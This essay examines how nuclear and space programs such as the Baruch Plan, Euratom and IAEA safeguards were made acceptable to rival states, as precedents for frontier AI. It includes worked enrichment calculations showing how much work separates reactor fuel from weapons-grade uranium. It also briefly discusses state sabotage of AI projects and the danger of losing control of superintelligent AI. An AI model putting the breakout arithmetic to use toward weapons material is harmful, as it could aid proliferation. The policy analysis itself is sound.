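# Shared and internationally approved nuclear and space programs as precedents for AI

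## What would make a rival tolerate a dangerous technology program?

Since 1946, states have tried several ways to make nuclear and space programs acceptable to states that had reason to fear them. The earliest was the Baruch Plan, an American proposal to put atomic energy under an international authority. In the 1950s six Western European states pooled their civil nuclear industries in Euratom, and in the 1970s Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany set up URENCO, a company that enriches uranium for power stations. Later examples include reserves of reactor fuel under international control, the ITER fusion reactor in France and the International Space Station. Some of these arrangements won over potential opponents, and others failed. They have drawn new interest because of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which rival governments may one day want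 to build together, or at least agree not to interfere with.

The aim in each case is legitimation, which means making a program acceptable to states that could otherwise oppose, sabotage or attack it. Legal approval can help but does not guarantee acceptance, since a country can have every approval available under international law and still frighten its neighbors. Acceptance matters most among rivals, meaning states that would feel threatened if the program turned to military use. A rival may be outside the arrangement or a full member of it.

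This fear is hard to dispel because a nuclear plant's present use is a poor guide to its future use. The machines that make reactor fuel can also make the core of a bomb, so a rival has to judge the plant by what it could make.

### How reactor fuel becomes bomb material

Natural uranium is 99.3 percent uranium-238 and 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope (variant of the element) that sustains the chain reaction in most reactors and in uranium bombs. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 percent, while weapons designers want about 90 percent. Uranium enriched to less than 20 percent is called low-enriched uranium (LEU), and uranium enriched to 20 percent or more is called highly enriched uranium (HEU).

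All enrichment plants now operating use gas centrifuges, which the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, describes in *Uranium Enrichment*. Operators convert the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and feed it into tall rotors that spin at 50,000 to 70,000 revolutions a minute. The slightly heavier uranium-238 molecules concentrate near the wall, so the gas near the center becomes a little richer in uranium-235. One machine enriches the gas only slightly, so plants link hundreds or thousands of them into cascades, in which each stage passes its richer gas to the next. The process can physically continue past 5 percent uranium-235, because an operator can feed low-enriched uranium back into the centrifuges to produce highly enriched uranium.

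Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU), which depend on how much sorting the uranium needs and not on the machine that does it. The measure goes back to the physicist Paul Dirac, who in 1941 assigned a "value" to uranium of any given concentration. In the form that Bernstein (2010) gives in *Another Dirac*, with *x* as the share of uranium-235:

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

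SWU = P × V(p) + T × V(t) − F × V(f)

P, T and F are the kilograms of product, leftover material ("tails") and feed, and p, t and f are their uranium-235 concentrations. The operator chooses how much uranium-235 to leave in the tails.

Enriching uranium to 4.5 percent for reactor fuel takes about 69 percent of the work needed to reach 90 percent for a bomb, and a state can do that much without breaking any rule. This assumes natural uranium feed at 0.711 percent and tails at 0.3 percent. One kilogram at 4.5 percent then needs 10.2 kilograms of feed, leaves 9.2 kilograms of tails, and takes 2.78 + (9.22 × 5.77) − (10.22 × 4.87), or about 6 separative work units (SWU). One kilogram at 90 percent takes about 193 SWU, roughly thirty times as much, but that comparison overstates the work left for a state with a stock of reactor fuel. Making the kilogram at 90 percent requires 21.4 kilograms of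 4.5 percent material, which already took 133 SWU to produce, so only about 60 SWU remain.

| Starting material | Kilograms needed for 1 kg at 90 percent | SWU already spent | SWU still to do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural uranium (0.711 percent) | 218 | 0 | 193 |
| Reactor-grade LEU (4.5 percent) | 21.4 | 133 | 60 |
| Uranium at 20 percent | 4.6 | 174 | 19 |

The last row is why the 20 percent line matters so much politically. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation estimates that a state at that point has done about 90 percent of the work, which agrees with the table. Holdren's *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* gives 71 percent for the step from 5 to 93 percent, using slightly different assumptions about the feed.

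Enriching uranium gets easier as it proceeds, mostly because there is less material left to process. Bernstein compares the task to looking for needles in a haystack, which gets easier as hay is removed. To make one kilogram of bomb material, a plant discards about 217 kilograms of depleted uranium, called tails, and it has discarded 197 of them by the time the uranium reaches 4.5 percent uranium-235.

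Larger enrichment plants give a nervous neighbor more to fear. In *Separation Theory*, Barzashka and Oelrich consider a plant just large enough to fuel one big power reactor. Fed with natural uranium, it could instead produce 565 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for 20 bombs. Fed with reactor fuel from its own stockpile, it could make enough for 52, or 85 if the operators were willing to waste more of the uranium-235. These are theoretical maximums that leave out the time needed to rearrange the cascades and build the weapons, but even if the real figures were much lower, a civilian plant would still have a serious military capacity.

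Plutonium can also be used to make a bomb. When uranium-238 in a reactor absorbs a neutron, over the following days it becomes plutonium-239, which can sustain a chain reaction too. Some of this plutonium stays in the spent fuel, and a reprocessing plant can separate it out. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports that international inspectors take eight kilograms as enough for a first weapon, and that plutonium makes up about 1 percent of a power reactor's spent fuel. Holdren puts a large reactor's fuel at 20,000 kilograms a year, and 1 percent of that is 200 kilograms, or 25 times the amount for a first weapon. This is hard to reconcile with the Center's conclusion that a bomb's worth would take a very long time to accumulate. The main obstacle is the reprocessing plant, which Holdren considers more demanding, more dangerous and harder to hide than enrichment.

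### What inspectors can promise

Safeguards are the accounting, measurement and inspection that outsiders use to detect the diversion of nuclear material from its declared use. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an autonomous body in the United Nations system that dates from 1957, carries out most of this work. The IAEA presents itself as an international auditor. It reasons that distrust between states can be a motive for acquiring nuclear weapons, so an independent audit that dispels distrust removes some of the motive. The audit is also meant to deter cheating by raising the risk of early detection. The formal goal in IAEA safeguards agreements is "timely detection" of the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material. For highly enriched uranium, a significant quantity is an amount containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

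Most states accept these inspections as their side of a bargain made in the 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Under Article II, states without nuclear weapons agree not to make or acquire them. Under Article III, they accept safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. In return, Article IV recognizes an "inalienable right" to develop and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. The article does not mention enrichment. Iran and other governments that want their own enrichment plants read the right as covering enrichment, though their rivals have often wished it did not.

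Safeguards have two limits that matter to a rival deciding whether to rely on them. First, inspectors can report a violation but cannot stop it. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) explains that the IAEA reports to a board of 35 states, which can refer a case to the UN Security Council, and only the Council can impose sanctions or authorize force. Safeguards therefore give a rival time to respond, but the warning helps only if the response is effective. Second, Article X of the treaty lets a state withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, and the state would keep its centrifuges and LEU. Leaving or breaking an arrangement in order to use its plant, material or knowledge for a weapon is called breakout. Barzashka and Oelrich calculate that a plant built for a single reactor could produce enough material for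 52 bombs a year, or about one a week.

The other limit is secrecy, because counting the material that a state has declared reveals little about a plant it has hidden. To look for such plants, the IAEA relies on an additional protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. The European Union, in a 2026 statement to the agency's board, called these protocols indispensable for credible assurance about undeclared activity. The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024, and 137 of them had both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol in force. It could conclude for only 75 of those 137 that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful use. This does not in itself put the other states under suspicion, but it means that inspectors could not give those states' rivals the strongest assurance available.

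### Four routes to acceptance

Inspection of national plants is one of four approaches that states have taken, and it requires the least of the inspected state. That state keeps its plant and its engineers, so it also keeps the same capability.

In a jointly owned plant, several states hold shares, sit on the board and divide the product, so a government that wanted to divert material would have to do it while its partners were watching. The World Nuclear Association claims only that shared ownership and operation bring a level of international scrutiny that a purely national facility is unlikely to get. The amount of scrutiny depends on the terms of ownership. Eurodif, an enrichment plant in France, had Italian, Spanish, Belgian and Iranian shareholders, whose shares entitled them to some of the product but gave them no access to the technology.

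A state can also do without the plant and accept an assurance of supply, a promise that it will receive fuel anyway. Since 2010, for example, Russia has hosted a small reserve of LEU at Angarsk in Siberia for delivery to other countries at the IAEA's request. This is the most reassuring outcome for a rival, because the state has no centrifuges to misuse, but it may be the least attractive to the state itself, which has to trust the supplier to deliver even after a quarrel.

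The remaining route is joint construction, as with ITER and the space station. Each member contributes its share of the cost in kind, by building components, and the machine works only when the members' parts are put together. Because the partners need one another, they have some protection regardless of how much of each other's work they can observe.

Whether a shared program reassures a rival depends heavily on whether the rival is a member. A member can have staff on site, a share of the product and something to lose if the project collapses. An outsider has to rely on published inspection results, its own intelligence services and its guesses about what the members intend. A program that reassures its members can still alarm outsiders, because several states pooling money and engineers can do more than any of them could alone, and partners who trust each other might later agree on a military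 use. A long list of members is therefore weak evidence that a program has satisfied the state most likely to attack it.

### Why the question arises for AI

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the major powers can already disable each other's most ambitious AI projects and would have good reason to do so. A state that built superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, could dominate its rivals if it kept control of the system and would endanger everyone if it lost control. Rivals would therefore sooner disable a project that came close than wait. They would start with espionage and covert tampering with training runs, then move to open cyberattacks on data centers or their power supply, and use missiles as a last resort. Because each state can expect this response, each has reason not to make the attempt. The paper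 calls this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

Data centers pose a problem similar to that of enrichment plants, because one that serves a consumer chatbot can look much like one that is training an AI system intended to achieve dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, so that nobody cripples ordinary services by mistake. They do not expect the standoff to last forever, and in their conclusion they envision a slow, "multilaterally supervised" development of superintelligence with negotiated sharing of the benefits. Every rival capable of sabotaging such a project would have to recognize it as exempt. One possible basis for that exemption is multilateral authorization, the approval of a project by several states or an international body under stated conditions.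 Hendrycks and colleagues give the supervised project only one sentence in their conclusion and do not explain who would approve it.

Nuclear precedents are an obvious place to look for an answer, partly because training frontier AI takes large, costly and visible facilities with few suppliers (Belfield, 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*).

The main objection to the sabotage theory is that acting on it could start the war it is meant to prevent. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) supports deterrence in some circumstances but warns of military escalation. It argues that deterrence would become unstable if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, because only the threat of missile attack would remain. Hendrycks and colleagues reply in part that states can agree on the steps of escalation in advance and build data centers far from cities,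 and they think missile strikes would probably be unnecessary. Analysts also disagree widely about whether a state would attack over AI. An exemption is less urgent if states would not attack, but the case for one is stronger if they would and the attack might escalate.

A promise alone from the leading state would probably not be enough to reassure a rival. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) points out that the power AI might bring could be worth far more than the reputation a state would lose by breaking its word, and that the leaders who made the promise may be replaced or may change their minds once dominance is within reach. But the paper also notes that a rival is unlikely to be certain that dominance is technically possible, that the leading state will achieve it, or that the leading state would use it to destroy the rival. A rival with those doubts needs only enough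 confidence in its survival to prefer waiting to attacking, and only until the balance of power shifts again.

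## Why did the Soviet Union refuse the Baruch Plan?

In 1946 the United States had atomic bombs, and had used two of them the year before, while its rival the Soviet Union had none. The United States presented the Baruch Plan, named after the financier who delivered it, to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, a group of twelve states that the General Assembly had set up in January with Stalin's agreement. The plan failed within six months.

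In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) studied the episode for lessons about later technologies, including AI. They call the failure overdetermined, meaning there were more than enough causes to produce it. That makes the causes hard to separate, and historians still disagree about how much each one mattered. Scholars have also written far more about the American side than the Soviet one.

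### An authority that would own the mines and plants

The plan began as a report for the State Department. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress, Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson chaired a committee on atomic controls and suggested a board of consultants to advise it on the technology. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency, led the board, and its members included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. The State Department released their work in March 1946 as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

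The consultants first considered a treaty that would outlaw atomic weapons and send inspectors to check, but decided against it (Atomic Archive, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*). Such a treaty would leave dangerous plants in the hands of rival governments, and they did not believe inspectors could make this safe. They proposed instead that an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations do all the dangerous work itself. The world later settled for roughly the treaty they had rejected, with the IAEA as the inspector.

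This Authority would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and of thorium, another metal that reactors can turn into bomb material. It would run the mines and refineries, take over the American plants at Hanford and Oak Ridge, which had made the material for the first bombs, and build other plants. Governments and companies could still do work the consultants considered safe, such as operating research reactors and, after some years, power reactors. They would need a license and would lease their fuel from the Authority, which would give its engineers a reason to visit. The consultants expected engineers who came to give advice to learn more than inspectors would.

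The Authority would also do research on atomic explosives, even though it was meant to rid the world of them. In the text that Atomic Archive reproduces, the consultants argued that the line between dangerous and safe work would move as physics advanced, and that the Authority could locate that line only if it knew more about weapons than any government did.

The main argument for international ownership was that it would make cheating easier to detect. If only the Authority could mine uranium, any other uranium mine would be a violation, whereas if governments could mine it for power stations, an inspector who found a mine would still have to show that some of the ore was being diverted. The consultants admitted that a state might hide a single site, but they thought no state could hide the whole chain of sites, from the mine to the bomb, that a secret weapons program would need. They were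 probably too confident. Prospectors later found uranium in places where nobody had expected it in 1946, as Wu points out, so the Authority would have had far more ground to watch than the consultants supposed.

Legal ownership would not stop a government from sending troops into a plant on its own soil, and the consultants thought that a United Nations guard could be little more than a token. They therefore wanted the Authority to spread its plants and stockpiles among the powers, so that if one state seized those on its territory, the others would have similar ones on theirs. They called this a strategic balance and meant it to hold even if the United Nations collapsed. A seizure would also give a clear warning, and they estimated that the state responsible would need a year or more to make enough weapons to affect a war.

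Spreading the plants among countries may be the part of the design most reassuring to a rival, since it does not depend on anyone's good faith. It would also have put plants capable of making bomb material within reach of every major power's army, including those of powers that had no such plants in 1946. The consultants accepted this openly. In the chapter on organization, which Atomic Archive reproduces, they wrote that as long as Hanford, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos were all in the United States, other countries could find security only in America's peaceful purposes or in secret atomic programs of their own.

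The report contained one serious technical error. The consultants believed that the Authority could "denature" uranium-235 and plutonium by mixing in another isotope, so that the material would still work in a reactor but not be readily usable in a bomb. They conceded that a state could remove the added isotope, though only with large installations and considerable skill. Scientists were criticizing the idea soon after the report came out, and Zaidi and Dafoe reject it as technically impossible. The weakness is easy to see with uranium, because the added isotope is uranium-238, which enrichment plants are built to remove.

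The error also had political consequences. Denaturing allowed the consultants to propose leaving power reactors in national hands under light inspection. Without it, the Authority would have had to own those reactors too or watch them closely, and either would have put more foreigners inside the Soviet Union.

### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch to present the American position, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch was 75, had made a fortune on Wall Street, and did not want to be a "messenger boy" for other people's report. He brought in several financiers and a mining engineer to help him revise it.

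The plan Baruch put to the Commission on June 14, 1946 kept the Authority and added penalties for violations. His speech, printed in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), listed offenses ranging from possessing a bomb to interfering with the Authority's work. He wanted the penalties to be as immediate and certain as possible, and he insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council be able to veto them. He argued that a state that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret, which left too little time for a long debate. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report had deliberately left enforcement out because its drafters did not want to propose terms that suggested mistrust of the Soviet Union, according to OSTI's *international control*, a US Energy Department history.

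Baruch also weakened the Authority's control over raw materials. Mining executives had lobbied him against international ownership, and his colleague John Hancock thought it violated the rights of private enterprise. The speech therefore gave the Authority "dominion" over uranium and thorium, a term vaguer than "ownership" that allowed private and national mines to continue under some form of control.

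The order of the plan's stages was another reason. One of the Authority's earliest jobs would be a complete survey of the world's uranium and thorium, for which the Soviet Union would have to admit foreign geologists. The United States would stop making bombs, and dispose of those it had, only after the control system was working. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this staging as a hidden American veto. Baruch wanted the Soviet Union to give up its formal veto over punishment, but the United States could abandon the plan partway through with little to lose, having kept its bombs and learned a good deal about the Soviet Union.

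Truman's own secretary of commerce, Henry Wallace, made the same criticism in 1946 by comparing the talks to a card game. The Soviet Union held two cards, American ignorance of its atomic research and of its uranium. The United States held a stockpile of bombs, working factories, long-range bombers and bases across half the globe. Wallace argued that the United States was asking the Soviet Union to show both its cards before the United States decided whether to keep playing.

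A survey of Soviet uranium would have shown American planners whether the Soviet Union lacked high-grade ore, as General Leslie Groves believed. Groves, who had run the American bomb project, predicted a long American monopoly partly because of this belief. In December 1945, he claimed that the United States and its partners controlled 97 percent of the world's uranium output.

### Gromyko's counterproposal and the vote

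Andrei Gromyko replied for the Soviet Union on June 19. He proposed a treaty that would ban the production, possession and use of atomic weapons and require the destruction of all existing ones within three months. Each state would punish violations under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would remain. He also wanted two committees, according to a cable the Australian delegation sent home that evening (Australian Delegation, United Nations, 1946). One would handle the exchange of scientific information, including industrial production methods, and the other would study how to police production, organize control and devise sanctions.

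This proposal had the same fault as Baruch's, in reverse. Only the United States had bombs to destroy, and it would have had to destroy them while a committee was still discussing how to conduct inspections. The Soviet Union could have continued a secret program throughout. Zaidi and Dafoe seem right that early disarmament made the proposal completely unacceptable to the United States.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko's proposal |
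| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uranium mines | The Authority owns or leases them, and runs them | National and private mines under the Authority's "dominion" | No change of ownership |
| Plants that make bomb material | The Authority owns and runs them | The Authority manages them and owns the product | No change of ownership |
| Inspection | Mainly of raw materials; elsewhere a by-product of shared work | Free access for the Authority's staff | Left to a committee |
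| Punishment | Not addressed | Swift, with no veto | National laws, with the veto kept |
| American bombs | Given up on a schedule still to be negotiated | Given up once the controls work | Destroyed within three months |

Most of the Commission preferred the American approach. Canada, Britain, China, Brazil and Mexico spoke for it on the day Gromyko presented his own. In July he told one of the Commission's committees that his government could not accept the American proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts". He also said, according to a news report in Papers Past's *Atomic Energy*, that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that only cooperation among nations could guarantee control.

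The Soviet line shifted somewhat in the autumn. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway traces the change through Stalin's cables. In October, Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, complained to Moscow that the delegation was conducting a "passive defense" and appeared to oppose verification altogether. In November, the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, asked Stalin's permission to call for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin agreed two days later. In December, the General Assembly unanimously passed a disarmament resolution that included much of Molotov's wording. In a message published by the Truman Library (1947), Truman described the resolution as the first unanimous agreement on control and inspection under a treaty, with no veto over how the system operated.

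Even so, the two governments came no closer on the Baruch Plan itself. At the end of December the Commission adopted a report that followed the American proposals in most respects. Ten states voted in favor, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto that it lacked in the Commission. In March 1947 the Council sent the matter back for further study.

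On the day of the vote, the two sides were still arguing about whether a ban on atomic weapons should come before agreement on controls. Gromyko again demanded an early convention banning the weapons that morning. The majority answered that a ban belonged inside an all-embracing treaty on control, according to a newspaper account in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The talks continued without result until November 1949, three months after the first Soviet atomic test.

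### How much the veto mattered

Baruch made the veto the center of the dispute, and several Americans thought it was the wrong issue to fight over. Wallace, Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the other signatories could respond as they saw fit, by war if necessary, and a UN veto would not stop them. Zaidi and Dafoe agree, calling the veto strategically irrelevant. Less than two weeks after Baruch's speech, James E. Doyle of the State Department advised Acheson that it was unwise to take up enforcement at that stage (*Memorandum by Mr. James E. Doyle*, 1946).

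Their argument shows that a veto could not have protected a violator from war, but Moscow may still have had good reason to want one. Baruch thought a simple majority should decide on penalties, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, and the December vote shows that the United States and its friends were likely to have that majority. They could have found the Soviet Union in violation and punished it with the United Nations' authority. A government that feared attack might well care about that, since international approval could bring more countries into a war against it. This is only an inference from the voting, however. In public, Gromyko defended the veto by appealing to the United Nations' unanimity rule.

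The veto was only one of several Soviet objections, and dropping Baruch's clause on it would not have resolved the others. Gromyko called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable", arguing that the Authority would end up interfering in the internal affairs of states. Soviet negotiators later accepted periodic inspections of declared plants but refused to have inspectors stationed permanently in any country. According to Wu, the Commission found that the Soviet proposals virtually ignored hidden plants.

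### The problem of who goes first

The order of concessions was a harder problem, because each government reasonably feared going first. In a later United Nations debate, summarized in an official report in the National Library of New Zealand, the Soviet side complained that the Baruch Plan "postponed everything essential". The plan made the abolition of the bomb depend on a long series of difficult conditions, and the United States could go on building bombs in the meantime.

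The United States had demobilized quickly after the war, and its remaining forces could not have held off a Soviet invasion of Europe, so many American policymakers saw the bomb as making up for this weakness. If the United States gave up the bomb and the controls then failed, it would have lost its main defense. Baruch told the Commission that a country would need more than words before giving up a winning weapon.

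The schedule could have been more even, for example if the United States had stopped producing bombs during the geological survey, but Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better drafting would have solved the problem. The two governments disagreed about how strong each side was, and so about what each step was worth. Access wide enough to convince Washington that the Soviet Union had no secret program would also have looked to Moscow like a threat to its survival. The Soviet Union did have a secret program, and competent inspectors would probably have found it.

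Domestic politics limited what the United States could offer early on. Baruch had assured the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the country would disclose nothing without safeguards and make no agreement without the consent of Congress. Washington was even shutting out Britain, its partner in the wartime bomb project. In April 1946 Truman told the British that he would share only basic scientific information, and the Atomic Energy Act, which he signed in August, outlawed the fuller cooperation they expected. Soviet leaders therefore had some reason to doubt that the United States would one day hand its knowledge to an international authority with a multinational staff.

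### Whether either side wanted an agreement

The historians Zaidi and Dafoe draw on think Stalin probably would not have accepted even a fairer schedule. In August 1945 he had launched a crash program to build a bomb. He does not seem to have feared the weapon's effects or the arms race that might follow, and he expected to catch up with the Americans or to compensate with larger conventional forces. Forty years later Gromyko wrote that he was certain Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb".

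The Carnegie Endowment (2005) also attributes the refusal to Stalin, saying he was close to having a bomb and would not accept limits on Soviet sovereignty. It is doubtful that he was close in 1946, when Soviet engineers were still struggling to build their first experimental reactor and the first Soviet test was three years away. Stalin had committed to building a bomb long before he could count on getting one.

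Gromyko's recollection is strong evidence, since he conducted the negotiations, but it came very late. He added that Stalin understood perfectly well that Truman would not give up atomic weapons. If so, Stalin refused partly because of what he expected of the Americans, and he might conceivably have behaved differently toward a government he trusted. The cables show Stalin and Molotov taking great care over the wording of proposals, but a government might do that either because it wanted an agreement or because it wanted to avoid blame for the lack of one. The Wilson Center's commentary cautions against assuming that the two men thought an agreement possible, or even desirable.

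The Americans were not eager for an agreement either, partly because of a bad forecast. Groves usually told people that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. Two senior science administrators, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, which proved nearly right. Officials who believed Groves thought international control would mean giving up decades of advantage. Baruch and his associates considered their plan the most the United States could safely offer, and they preferred no agreement to a more generous one. Truman had lost interest by mid-1946.

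Both governments still had uses for the talks. American officials hoped to satisfy public opinion at home and make sure the Soviet Union took the blame if the talks failed. Soviet officials hoped to embarrass the United States and learn about its bomb program. Shane Maddock sees the plan as an obvious propaganda ploy, while Zaidi and Dafoe think Baruch more likely had several motives, including vanity, caution about Soviet cheating and a wish to protect private industry.

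Propaganda explains some of the negotiators' actions, such as the late Soviet move toward inspection, which followed Skobeltsyn's complaint that the delegation's position looked weak. It explains the refusal less well, because governments also try to win public support in negotiations that succeed, and these two governments had stronger reasons to say no.

### Whether the original report would have fared better

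Baruch himself added some of the terms that offended Moscow. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report did not address the veto or punishments, and it treated the schedule as something for governments to negotiate. If Baruch had kept to the report, Gromyko would have had fewer terms he could easily attack.

But the sequencing problem was already in the consultants' report. Its section on the transition, which Atomic Archive reproduces, also put control of raw materials first, as an essential condition for everything that followed. The consultants pointed out that American plants would stay in the United States throughout the transition, and assured readers that if the plan broke down, the country would be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons". The State Department had published the report, so Soviet officials could read that assurance. The hidden veto, as Zaidi and Dafoe call it, was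 largely present before Baruch changed the plan, though he made it more threatening by adding punishments.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report went further than the Baruch Plan on international ownership. Acheson believed that the Russians would accept ownership more easily than heavy inspection, and he told Hancock so when Baruch's team wanted to rely less on ownership and more on inspection. Gromyko's attacks on both ideas suggest that Acheson was too hopeful. The report's proposal to spread nuclear plants among countries for strategic balance could not have made it more acceptable to Moscow than Baruch's plan, because Baruch had kept that proposal.

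Historians differ on how far Baruch departed from the report. OSTI says he largely adopted it and made one major change, on enforcement. Zaidi and Dafoe list several crucial changes and consider the result more hawkish, but they still doubt that a better process would have produced an agreement. Wu put more of the blame on American diplomacy, which she thought relied too much on a technical scheme and paid too little attention to what the Soviet Union needed. Later historians, who have used Soviet documents that Wu did not have in 1972, put more weight on Stalin's role, and their view is better supported. If they are right, the Soviet Union would probably have refused the original report too, though more politely.

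Zaidi and Dafoe think that only very different circumstances could have led to international control. They cite the historian Vladislav Zubok's speculation that Stalin's successors might have been more accommodating if he had died in the fall of 1945. They also mention the possibility that the United States and the Soviet Union had been equally strong in both nuclear and conventional forces. Each could then have given up the same things at the same time, without either having to disarm or open its territory first.

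## How did Euratom make West German nuclear power acceptable?

Ten years after the Baruch Plan failed, six West European states tried a milder form of international ownership among themselves. Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany signed the treaty creating the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) on March 25, 1957, and it took effect on January 1, 1958. West Germany's partners and the United States accepted a German nuclear industry on Euratom's terms. The Soviet Union refused to rely on Euratom until the late 1960s, when it secured a right for the IAEA to check Euratom's work.

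### The fear of a German bomb

Germany had occupied all or part of each of its five partners during the war, which had ended only twelve years before they signed the Euratom treaty. In October 1954, as part of the settlement that let West Germany rearm and join NATO, Chancellor Konrad Adenauer promised that his country would not manufacture nuclear weapons on its territory. The promise did not stop West Germany from helping to make them in another country or from obtaining them from an ally.

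Parts of the French government feared that West Germany would acquire a bomb, according to *The Principles of Nuclear Control* (Ozga, 2001), a history of nuclear inspection. Prime Minister Guy Mollet said that whoever owned the fuel would be able to make weapons. In January 1956 he backed a plan by Jean Monnet, a French campaigner for European unity, under which a common organization would own all fissile material and use it only for peaceful purposes. Mollet also renounced a French bomb. If every member gave up weapons, West Germany could be an equal member without gaining a legal right to make them. The renunciation did not last, because too many people in the French government wanted to keep the option of a bomb.

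The fear soon proved to have some basis. In November 1957, eight months after the six governments signed the treaty, the French, Italian and West German defense ministers secretly agreed to cooperate on modern arms, including nuclear ones. They discussed paying jointly for an enrichment plant in France, where Adenauer's promise about German territory would not have applied. Charles de Gaulle stopped the nuclear part soon after he returned to power in June 1958, and the historian Jenny Raflik dates France's dream of a European bomb to 1954–58 in her chapter of Badalassi and Gloriant's *France, Germany, and Nuclear Deterrence*. But some of the nuclear work may have continued. Wilson Center's *Ministry of Defense Memorandum to the Minister of Defense Andreotti* (1960), an Italian file from May of that year, collects progress reports from the three countries' committees on "co-owned nuclear weapons".

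The episode shows that Bonn wanted some access to nuclear weapons. It is weaker evidence that Bonn planned a purely German bomb, because Bonn was working with the neighbor that had the most reason to fear one.

### Ownership, supply and inspection

Article 86 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) makes Euratom the owner of all "special fissile materials", chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium. But Article 87 gives whoever properly holds the material an unlimited right to use and consume it, and the holder takes any gain or loss in its value. The plants stay under national property law. Euratom therefore holds little more than a legal title, whereas the Authority proposed in the Acheson-Lilienthal Report would have run the enrichment plants itself.

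The treaty also set up a Supply Agency as an intermediary between producers and users. The Agency has the first right to buy ores and fissile material produced in the Community, and the exclusive right to sign supply contracts, including contracts for imports. It must treat all users alike. Under this system no member could secretly build up its own source of uranium, which appealed to nervous neighbors. Bonn disliked the idea. Ozga reports that West German negotiators wanted Euratom to have "custody" of the material rather than ownership, and that in November 1956 they accepted the purchasing monopoly only with exceptions for shortages and abusive prices.

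Inspection is the strongest part of the treaty. Operators must tell the Commission, Euratom's executive, the basic technical features of their plants and keep records of all the material they use or produce. The Commission must also approve the chemical methods used in reprocessing. Its inspectors may see the places, data and people they need at any time. If someone blocks them, the Commission can ask the president of the European Court of Justice for an order enforcing the inspection, and the president must rule within three days. In an emergency, the Commission can issue the order itself and seek the Court's approval afterwards.

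The Commission can punish a company with a warning, the loss of financial or technical help, up to four months under outside management, or the removal of its nuclear material. No member government can veto these penalties. Baruch had demanded punishment without a veto in 1946, and six governments accepted a small version of it under Euratom. The penalties apply to companies, however, and if a government defies the Commission, the Commission can only take it to court.

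Ozga judges that Euratom's inspection system came closer than the IAEA's to what the Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed. Euratom's inspectors dealt with plant operators directly rather than through governments, and the Commission wrote the detailed rules for each plant, whereas the IAEA had to negotiate them. Rules adopted in 1959 and 1960 also let the Commission compare the sending plant's record of a shipment with the receiving plant's.

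### How France kept its bomb

Under Article 77, inspectors check that nobody diverts material from the use its holder has declared, whether or not that use is peaceful. Article 84 exempts from safeguards any material that is being specially processed for defense needs or that is in a military establishment after such processing. Community ownership covers only material under safeguards, so it excludes material in a weapon.

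France had insisted on this freedom. Its negotiators offered a four-year pause in building a bomb, provided that every member except West Germany could continue weapons research during it. They wanted safeguards to apply to the other countries but not to France. The Dutch in particular objected to a separate French military program, but the other governments gave way because they needed France to join. In April 1956 a committee under the Belgian foreign minister, Paul-Henri Spaak, dropped the requirement to renounce nuclear weapons. France tested its first bomb in February 1960.

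Article 84 does not name France, so under its wording any member could use the exemption. West Germany could not do so at home because of its 1954 promise. The six members were therefore equal under the treaty, while a separate document held West Germany to a stricter rule. Bonn probably found this easier to accept than a treaty that singled it out. However, the treaty itself did not forbid a joint weapons project like the one the three defense ministers agreed on.

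Britain took part in the early talks but withdrew. British officials thought Euratom would force them to share nuclear secrets and make their weapons program depend on uranium that Britain did not control. Even this weakened system was evidently too intrusive for a government that relied on nuclear weapons, unless it could win exemptions as France had.

### What never worked as designed

The supply monopoly was the largest disappointment. Under Article 76, the Council, where the member governments vote, was supposed to confirm or replace the supply rules after seven years, but it did neither. France treated the rules as no longer in force and traded without the Agency until the Court of Justice ruled in 1971 that they still applied. In practice, users and producers have mostly negotiated their own contracts and sent them to the Agency to sign.

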